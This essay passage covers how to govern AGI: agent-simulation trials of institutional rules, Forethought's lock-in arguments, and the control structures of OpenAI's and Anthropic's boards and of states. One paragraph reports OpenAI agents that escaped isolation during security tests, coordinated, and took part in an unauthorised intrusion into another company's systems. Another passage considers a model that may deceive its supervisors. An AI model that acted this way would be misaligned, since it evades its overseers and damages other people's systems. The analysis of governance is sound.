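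Weyl also complained that Alexander had ignored his newer examples, above all the spectrum auctions. In the 2019 essay, he had argued that the auction designs created holdout problems and huge payouts for people who could coordinate to exploit the rules, often expert friends of the designers. In the incentive auction, an investor who owned three television stations in one city could keep one out of the sale to make the government pay more for the other two.

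It is less clear who spoiled the design. Weyl blames a closed circle of economists, but stations could hold out because the 2012 law behind the auction let them choose whether to sell, and the economists couldn't change that. Economists themselves also spotted the weakness while the auction was still under way, when four of them, led by Ulrich Doraszelski, described the tactic in a working paper using the kind of formal model that Weyl distrusts. This somewhat supports Alexander, although their warning came too late to change the rules.

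Both men want rules that outsiders can check, but they disagree about whether unstructured public comment improves decisions. Alexander's best evidence against it is the San Francisco Bay Area, where he says planners who consult the neighbours are mostly told that nobody should build anything. An AGI board that held open hearings would have a similar problem, because the companies' lawyers would attend every hearing and the board would miss users such as a nurse in Nairobi who might know that a model gives dangerous advice in Swahili. The charter could limit favouritism by keeping a fixed rule in force between reviews, and it could require the board to seek out and question users before each review.

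In a later essay, *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) favours many overlapping institutions that represent groups as well as individuals. Such systems often fix the list of groups permanently. Lebanon, one of his examples, divides political offices among its religious communities and hasn't held an official census since 1932. Weyl therefore adds a principle of adaptation, under which the recognised groups change as society does. An AGI body that reserved seats for today's AI companies and trade unions would need a way to drop them.

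### Trying institutions out on AI agents

Researchers can now run a rough trial of a new rule in an afternoon on a population of AI agents, which are AI models that take actions on their own. The effect of a rule is hard to isolate in human societies because societies with different rules also differ in their people, wealth and history. Törnberg proposes comparing populations of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. In his example of scientific publishing, agents in one population might have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, while reviewing is voluntary in the other. He would score what a population achieves separately from whether it respects its limits, since a rule could improve the first and damage the second. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers built on these ideas, so he isn't a neutral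 judge of them.

Several teams have run experiments of this kind. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had eight agents, four buyers and four sellers, trade under five sets of market rules. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome was three trades with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. With the same incentives in both cases, the agents achieved 89% of that gain when everyone submitted a sealed price and a central rule matched them, and 56% when random pairs bargained.

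*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tested teams of agents organised like seven historical governments on 23 short office tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising data. In the team modelled on Tang China, one office drafts a plan, another can send it back, and six ministries carry it out. The team modelled on Edo Japan hands parts of the job to units that work independently. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the arrangements.

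| | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| US federal government | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| One agent alone | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |

Each model did best under a different government. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer sometimes rejected 15 drafts in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of time without an approved plan. Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, so luck may explain some of the ranking. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangement shrank from around 60 points to 8 to 12 points. These experiments also tested performance on office work, which is weak evidence about who should hold power.

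*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state of 17 AI agents with traumatic memories and hidden agendas, then put it through a budget crisis and a water shortage. With a minimal charter and free debate, the state scored 1.85 on an index of language about grabbing or keeping power. A charter of principles lowered the score to 0.92, and adding an AI mediator lowered it to 0.45. The number of policies enacted rose from two to six and then nine. These results are weaker evidence for written charters than they appear, because the experiment put the charter directly into the instructions of the legislators and ministers. It told the agents to put public welfare first, then counted how often they talked about power. The effect may not carry over to human politicians, who can read the same charter and ignore it.

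Agents can also write the rules themselves. Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery shared by five agents, who propose laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of communities that finished with nobody starving from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for running six such tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, lawmaking made no significant difference, mainly because the agents kept drafting laws to expel a member and then voting them down. The same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion lay in the future. Directors may likewise readily agree to a clause in an AGI charter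 that might one day stop some unnamed product, but their consent reveals little about how they will vote when the clause would stop a specific product with a launch date.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) extends the method to polycentric governance. Its agents can found a decision-making centre, resign from running it, or move to a rival. They know how their own centre has treated them but can't see how it has privately exploited others, roughly like an employee choosing between two companies.

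Agents also develop rules that no experimenter gave them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during security tests found a way to communicate. As Törnberg recounts, they developed shared conventions and divided up the work, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems. This is one incident in an unusual setting, but it shows that informal rules can develop alongside formal ones even among agents with no shared childhood, religion or trade, and apparently much faster than among people. Anyone who tests a charter on agents should therefore record what the agents start doing that the charter doesn't mention.

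### Do the results carry over to people?

There is some direct evidence that they don't. When sellers in Chupilkin's markets posted fixed prices and buyers could only accept or refuse, the buyers got 84% of the gains. Human sellers in similar experiments usually charge the competitive price or more. The selling agents seem to have set their prices lower than they needed to make a sale. Chupilkin cautions against treating the results as measurements of human markets, since nobody paid the agents or gave them time to learn from bad trades.

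The agents are also suggestible. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents that would vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Few people would change their minds about that so easily. A thousand simulated societies that run on the same model also share its quirks.

Even so, some findings don't depend on agents resembling people. If an agent discovers that a director can postpone a vote forever by leaving the room, the loophole is in the text, and a human lawyer could use it too. A company could have thousands of agents search a draft charter for such loopholes before anyone signs it. A search that finds none is weaker evidence, because people might try something the agents would never think of, such as offering a director's son a job. On the ladder of evidence, these tests belong between checking a design on paper and trying it on volunteers. They would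 rank higher for an institution whose members will be AI agents, provided the test uses the same models.

### Institutions that could keep their goals for a million years

If AI agents staffed an institution permanently, correcting it could become much harder. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) claims that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any written goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument runs as follows:

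1. An institution could store its goals in a digital mind that understands them in detail, and keep copies in many places.
2. When a hard case came up, it could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask what the goals require.
3. AI systems could do all the essential work, so no human official would have to stay loyal, and supervisors could keep testing those systems and resetting any that drifted.
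4. If the institution began with overwhelming military and economic power, it could stop anyone from overthrowing it.

Part of the method is to use several copies of an AI. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of drifting, and they drift independently, the chance that most of them drift is about one in 100,000. The extra copies don't help if a single persuasive argument would mislead all five. Forethought is less sure about preventing this kind of drift than about preserving information. It suggests that an especially cautious institution could refuse to let its systems consider such arguments, even if that meant an end to philosophy. The whole claim is about what is feasible, and it assumes that people first learn how to give an AI the goals they intend.

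If the claim is right, it answers much of the argument in *Against Design*, because a stored mind that knew what the drafters meant could reject new uses like those that changed the Commerce Clause.

It would also preserve the drafters' mistakes. That raises *L*, the loss from adopting a bad design, relative to *G*, the loss from rejecting a good one. Adopting a design is justified only if the probability that it is good exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*), so this threshold rises too. Suppose a bad design does as much harm each year as a good one does good, and people who reject a design can reconsider it after ten years. If they could also remove a bad design after ten years, *L* equals *G* and the threshold is 50%. If a bad design would last a thousand years, *L* is a hundred times *G* and the threshold is 99%. No drafter of an AGI charter will have enough evidence by 2027 to be 99% confident that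 the design is good.

Forethought points out that an institution could be stable against everything except changes people endorse, such as the result of a vote. This is attractive, but somebody must decide what counts as a real vote. If the stored mind decides, voters can't correct a mistake in its idea of voting.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting also has a downside, because some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building AGI first, and each would rather be sure of half the gains than gamble on getting all of them. Both would sign an agreement today to share the gains. Once one is clearly ahead, it has no selfish reason to sign. A sunset clause would ruin this agreement, since the leading country could let it lapse.

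### Settling as little as possible

Most clauses in a charter don't depend on that kind of shared ignorance, and for these a 2026 proposal recommends settling as little as possible in advance. Its reasoning is that people may turn out to want very different things, and the wider that range, the more likely it is that someone will have good reason to want what a restriction forbids. It therefore recommends that drafters forbid only what they are confident is bad, and aim to preserve people's capacity to pursue whatever goals they later have. Watney likewise favours AI policies that keep options open, and quotes two lawyers who want governments to build the capacity to make important decisions well when they arise.

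The rest of the proposal depends on the step from uncertainty to fewer restrictions. The author calls this step the least mature part, says an AI model helped heavily with the draft, and admits to not having verified it. For now, the step should be treated as a conjecture.

How much a charter should settle depends on how easily people can amend it. Suppose that banning some use of AGI prevents 1 unit of harm, but that a permanent ban would cause 20 units of harm if people later had good reason to want that use. The ban is then a mistake if the chance of their having such a reason is above 5%. If people could lift the ban after a year, so that it caused only 2 units of harm, it would be a mistake only if that chance were above 50%.

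Leaving a question out of a charter can also settle it permanently. If the charter doesn't mention publishing model weights, the company is free to publish them, and nobody can make them secret again. A ban that four of the five directors can lift next year keeps both choices available.

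## Judging company boards that are meant to govern AGI

A board can lift or keep a ban next year only if its members still have their seats and the company still obeys them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body to protect the public when safety and profit conflict. Both bodies have considerable powers on paper. Four questions help to work out how much of that power is real:

1. Who can remove whom? The right to dismiss a chief executive is worth little if the chief executive's allies can dismiss the directors first.
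2. Who can change the rules? A safeguard lasts only until somebody with enough votes wants to be rid of it.
3. Who supplies the money and the staff? Investors and employees can defeat a board without casting a vote, by threatening to leave.
4. Has anyone used the power against resistance? If a board has only ever approved what management wanted, nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

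OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in control. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its members chose their own successors, and shareholders could not remove them. The directors also had no legal duty to increase profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, and Altman had helped design this arrangement.

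On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them owned a share of a company that investors valued at over $80 billion, and stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

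The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff, even though nobody had amended a rule or outvoted them. Anyone judging the board by the first two questions alone would have thought it very strong.

One episode can't show that every such board would lose. The directors gave the staff little explanation and didn't claim that Altman was about to release a dangerous model. If they had published alarming test results, some employees might have sided with them. Even so, the failure is strong evidence against the design. Under the earlier illustrative survival rates of 90% for good designs and 5% for bad ones, someone who had given OpenAI's design a 50% chance of working should have lowered that to about 10%.

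Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to step in. They had lost the fight, so they had some reason to blame the system rather than their own tactics, but few people had seen that system as closely.

### The agreement with two attorneys general

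In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have taken control of the business away from the nonprofit. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Campaigners and a lawsuit by Elon Musk had added to the pressure. OpenAI was also short of time, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to cut a very large investment if the company didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the attorneys general didn't depend on the company's staff or investors, and they could have delayed the restructuring by going to court.

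Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% and the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

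The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which has become much stronger since it began. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left four months later, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024). The committee now has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

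The membership of the Foundation's board is a weaker point. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company in autumn 2026, finds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If a simple majority decides, removing the company's directors takes six votes. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need four of the other nine to vote against a board they belong to. The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent.

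One of the two is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center and has advised the US government on testing AI models. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a director with no seat on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

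The *OpenAI Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as closer to publicity, since it followed an uproar over OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems. The OpenAI Foundation calls him an independent voice and argues that its governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. He does seem independent. He has said that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have found a less critical expert. But he has one vote in 11, and in July the Foundation had appointed two new directors from banking and finance to both boards.

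Directors also have financial conflicts of interest. The critics point to documents from Musk's lawsuit showing that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner. These interests don't prove that anyone made a corrupt decision, but they show that barring directors from holding shares in the company they oversee doesn't prevent all financial conflicts, because a director with shares in a supplier also gains when the company expands.

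Even a director with no private investments has a financial reason to hesitate before halting a release. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so if halting a release cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charity. The pressure may grow if OpenAI goes public, which it hopes to do in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

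Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever stopped a release that management wanted. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted anything, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could disclose each refusal a year later without revealing much to competitors.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

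Anthropic's seven founders all used to work at OpenAI. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, anxious investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was working out its structure, says in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought she could see it happening.

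In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the company's directors. The trust was designed to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. Christiano was one of the first five. Under the rules Anthropic described that year, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust could at first choose one of the company's five directors, and was due to choose a majority over time.

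Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had sold them at $83 each, and the offering and a private sale to several technology companies together raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The prospectus sets out five classes of share, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarises roughly as follows.

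| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, with a single share | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with some limits | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
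| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust can freely choose only three of the company's seven directors, although newspapers often say it chooses four. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the other shareholders elect another three, and the founders' 50.1% decides those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but The Standard explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust counts as controlling the company. The trust's formal control therefore helps a founder keep a seat on the committee that can block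 the trust's nominee.

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast the founders' whole 50.1% share. Four founders who agree can win any general vote, however the public votes. If the founders can't agree, their share is split in proportion to everyone else's votes, so a public majority wins. A founder loses their place if they leave, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause.

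### Who can rewrite the rules at Anthropic?

The founders' share is a recent addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first contained no such share, which left the trust as the main controlling body. A later draft added it. There may have been good reasons for the change, since the founders know the technology better than most investors do and their 50.1% makes a hostile takeover much harder. But it gave people who already ran the company a large new power shortly before anyone else could buy shares.

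The share has no expiry date and starts to lapse only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who won every contested seat would usually need two annual elections to gain a majority. If the trust's share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

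The trust's own powers are less secure. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust grew more powerful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

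Some way of overruling the trust is reasonable, because trustees can also make mistakes or fall under somebody's influence. But the people who can overrule it have a large financial interest in the decisions it exists to check. The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces their personal interest in profit, but like the OpenAI Foundation, they would have less money to give to good causes after a halt.

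Anthropic's bills also limit how long it could hold back a model. By the end of September it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could hold back one model for several months without running out of money, but a halt of several years could exhaust its funds. Customers also have some influence, since the largest five supply about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

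Anthropic has given up revenue for safety before. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, and it told investors it had decided against making image and video generators so it could spend its computing power on research and safety. Those decisions are evidence about the present managers, who made them willingly, but very little evidence about what would happen if the managers wanted to release a model and the trust didn't. Anthropic has not reported any case of the trust removing a director against the founders' wishes.

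### Trying to halt a profitable release

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have each finished a model that should bring in $50 billion, but tests suggest the model may deceive the people supervising it. Each chief executive thinks the tests are unreliable and wants to go ahead, while OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust want to stop.

| Step | Who could block it at OpenAI | Who could block it at Anthropic |
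|---|---|---|
| Learn about the tests | Managers and staff | Managers and staff |
| Decide to halt | Committee members who also sit on the company's board | The trustees themselves |
| Turn the decision into an order | The full Foundation board, if it can replace committee members | Any four of the seven directors |
| Replace a chief executive who disobeys | Six of the 11 Foundation directors | Any four of the seven directors |
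| Keep the company running afterwards | Staff, investors and suppliers | Staff, investors and suppliers |

The first step is hard because neither group runs the tests, and a manager could describe a worrying result as a technical glitch. OpenAI's committee consists of directors, who can at least demand documents, while Anthropic's trustees aren't directors and depend more on what the company tells them. Leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, who could give both groups a second source of information.

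At OpenAI, the committee can then order a halt by itself. It had four members in 2025. If Christiano became a fifth, he and Kolter would need one more vote, which would have to come from someone who also sits on the company's board. They might get it, especially as the 2025 terms require directors to ignore profit when they decide about safety. If Altman refused to halt, the committee would need the Foundation to replace the company's directors, or those directors to dismiss him. The same nine people hold most of the votes in both cases.

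Anthropic's trust can't order a halt, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that it can't dismiss the chief executive either. It has to persuade directors, who must weigh the shareholders' interests as well as the public's. If its three directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed, but that would secure only three of the seven votes. The fourth would have to come from somebody the founders had helped to elect or from the seventh director, whom the trust can't replace without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also says in Boston 25 News that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

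The founders might also refuse to approve anyone for the seventh seat, leaving six directors who split three to three. A motion normally fails on a tie, so management could still release a model if the rules allowed it to proceed unless the board voted to stop it. If releases instead required board approval, a tie would block them. This would give the trust's three directors a veto while the seat was empty, without changing who appoints anyone.

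Even if a company obeys an order to halt a release, it could come under pressure to resume it. Staff would know about the order within hours, and at a listed company the share price would probably fall. An employee with $3 million in shares would lose $600,000 if the price fell by a fifth. Rivals would be offering jobs by the evening, as Microsoft did in 2023. Employees who joined because they care about safety might support the halt, and a clear public explanation would help them do so. OpenAI's committee has one advantage, because the attorneys general could ask a court to enforce the promises the company made to them. At Anthropic, Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public interest. Members of the public can't sue under that rule, and shareholders are more likely to complain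 about a halted release than about a dangerous one.

On paper, OpenAI's committee has the stronger power to stop a release, and Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company. OpenAI could appoint more directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, and Anthropic could let the trust alone choose the seventh director. Either change would take votes from people who now have them, so a company's willingness to make it would be fairly good evidence that it wants the design to work.

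### Are shareholders better at handling uncertainty?

The economist Richard Langlois gives reasons to worry about restraining profit at all, whereas critics of these structures usually complain that they don't restrain it enough. *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* (Langlois 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract for every future event. Somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open, and that person is the owner. Following the economist Frank Knight, Langlois stresses that people in business often can't list the possibilities, let alone put probabilities on them.

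Langlois accepts shareholder ownership as the least bad arrangement for companies. Workers, suppliers and lenders can protect themselves fairly well by contract. A lender, for example, can demand a fixed repayment and a claim on a building. Shareholders get only what is left after everyone else has been paid, so they are the easiest to exploit and have the strongest reason to want the whole company to do well. Managers already control the company from day to day, and if they also had the owners' legal rights, nobody could stop them from pursuing their own projects. Langlois thinks shareholder ownership evolved from medieval church corporations and chartered trading companies because it copes well with uncertainty. He thinks theories that ask managers to serve everybody affected by a company assume knowledge that nobody has.

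A serious criticism of Founder LLC is that the seven people who control 50.1% of general votes own about a tenth of the company. Two of them are Anthropic's chief executive and president. If the seven spend shareholders' money badly in the name of humanity, the other shareholders can't outvote them. "Humanity's benefit" is also a much vaguer target than profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, warns in Boston 25 News that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble sincerely believe they are doing good but may not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

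Shareholder companies evolved by competing for customers and capital, and that process has never selected for avoiding a catastrophe that kills people who own no shares. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 99% chance of gaining $50 billion from releasing a model and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it and does $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. A board that served its shareholders perfectly would release the model, because they would gain about $34.5 billion on average, even though everyone else would lose an average of $200 billion.

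Langlois's supporters could answer that many shareholders own shares across the economy. An index fund that holds Anthropic also holds airlines, banks and hospitals, which a disaster would ruin, so it has some reason to oppose the release. Khaleej Times reports an estimate that by the end of the year such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. But the founders' 50.1% means the funds can't outvote them, even if the funds' interests are closer to the public's. The funds also mostly lack the staff to judge a safety test. Most of the people at risk own no shares, which is partly why the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed opening ownership of an AGI company to the whole world.

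Lawmakers and investors improved the rules of shareholder ownership after thousands of trading companies, railways and banks went bankrupt, but releasing the wrong AGI might leave nobody able to correct the rules. So although the long record of shareholder ownership is good evidence about how to run a car maker or a software business, it is weak evidence about who should decide whether to release a model that could do permanent harm.

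Much of Langlois's case is compatible with a narrow veto. Shareholders could still choose most directors and judge prices, products and investments, while a few outsiders with no financial interest decided only whether the company may release a dangerous model. The outsiders would need good test results, seats that the founders couldn't take away, and a court or regulator that would enforce a refusal even if most of the staff threatened to resign, but they wouldn't need to know how to maximise humanity's benefit.

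## Judging states as governors of AGI

Outsiders who could veto a release would need a court or regulator to back them, and courts and regulators belong to states. So perhaps a state itself should govern AGI. The United States has a record that no company's safety committee has. Its institutions, which were partly designed and partly evolved, have survived a civil war, a depression and about 120 national elections.

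### Where a long record counts

A state's long record reduces the new evidence it has to produce, but only for the kinds of work it has done before. American courts have ordered companies to stop selling things for generations, and the companies mostly obey. A law that let a court halt the release of a model would therefore need little further proof that companies would comply. But a new agency has no more of a record of telling safe models from dangerous ones than a new company board does.

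States have some experience with one comparable technology, nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them and have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used one in war since 1945. By the rule of three, that suggests a rate of use below about 0.6% per country per year. This estimate makes states look better than it should, because the nine deter one another and so aren't independent cases. Restraint is also easier with a warhead, which is useful while it sits in a silo, than with an AGI, whose owner gains more the more it is used.

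Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for putting a government in charge of the first AGI project. It starts from the possibility that AI improves so quickly that whoever builds AGI first becomes more powerful than everyone else. The project's leaders would decide the AGI's goals, so the project's internal rules would in effect become the constitution of a world government. Nobody has designed or tested corporate rules for that purpose. A chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, and if the board held firm, power would lie with the largest shareholders. Democracy is the best way of handling political power that people have tried. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project eventually, and hastily if it hasn't prepared.

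The criticism of companies is convincing, since OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive and could not keep him out. But Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a government to become a world government, because the state around it has an army and can intervene. When the state runs the project, only other countries can intervene. If, for example, a company's project had a 5% chance of ending in unchecked power and a state's had a 20% chance, the company would have to be more than four times as bad a ruler for the state to be the safer choice. Nobody knows the real percentages, and Forethought calls its conclusions weakly held. It claims only that the scenario makes government leadership more desirable.

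*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026), a version of the same note posted for discussion, concedes that governments face fewer checks than companies. One reader replied that democracies have never faced a situation in which elected people could seize so much power so quickly. That seems right, so two centuries of American history are weaker evidence about how a democracy would govern AGI than about how it would handle taxes.

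### Capture from within

In a simple model, MacAskill and rosehadshar assume a 20% chance that a democracy's leader at any one time has authoritarian impulses. If each leader is an independent draw, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the next five has them. A state project that lasts for decades therefore needs rules that hold when a president tries to break them.

Companies can also capture a state gradually, by paying for campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund with no limit on its election spending, began with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The fund's Democratic arm spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote a New York law on AI safety disclosures, and Bores lost, according to The New Republic's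 *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* He had support from an affiliate of Public First Action, a rival group to which Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026. Candidates who want help against one AI company's money may therefore end up relying on money from another AI company.

Money has had limits, though. By October, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without a new donation, while groups that favour safety rules were gaining ground. Some of its early wins also prove little. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that its conservative affiliate spent $747,550 and $511,025 on two Texas candidates whose races were never close. (They may still take its calls.)

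Officials can acquire a stake more directly. By June 2026, senior members of the Trump administration had reportedly discussed buying shares in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A government that owned shares could lose money by halting a release, just as the OpenAI Foundation could. Regulators can also become entangled with a company without owning any of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board that month to reinstate its chief executive, while his Commerce Department was responsible for licensing the company's chip exports to China.

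### People without a vote and soldiers without a job

Even a state that nobody has captured answers mainly to its own citizens, and only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Forethought plays down this exclusion by noting that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a reasonable way to think about the range of moral views represented. But it offers little reassurance to people in other countries, because Americans who disagree about almost everything else may still agree to put American safety first.

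The states' good record also depends partly on people whom AI could replace. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that his warning system's report of American missiles was a false alarm. Legislators could keep such refusals possible by reserving certain posts for humans. They could also require military AI to refuse illegal orders, but that safeguard would depend heavily on who trained the AI to recognise them.

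### From an election to an enforceable rule

A democracy combines its citizens' views in several steps, each with its own delay.

| Stage | Whose views count | American case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters | Congress elected in November 2026 | Two months to take office, two years to the next vote |
| Legislature | Both houses and the president | FRONTIER Act, drafted in June 2026 | Still under revision in November |
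| Agency | Officials | Rules under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Due 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Court | Judges | Suits against Colorado's 2024 AI Act | No ruling before the state replaced the act in May 2026 |

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and announced GPT-6.2 in November. That is roughly one new model every three months. At that pace, if the new Congress took a year to pass a law and an agency took another 90 days to write the rules, OpenAI could release about five more models before the rules were ready. Someone would probably also challenge the rules in court.

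Elections are also a crude way to elicit views on AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, yet *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters answered a direct question about data centres when they passed more than 30 measures to restrict them, but nobody asked them who should be able to stop a model release. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters to judge politicians' answers to that question only in 2028.

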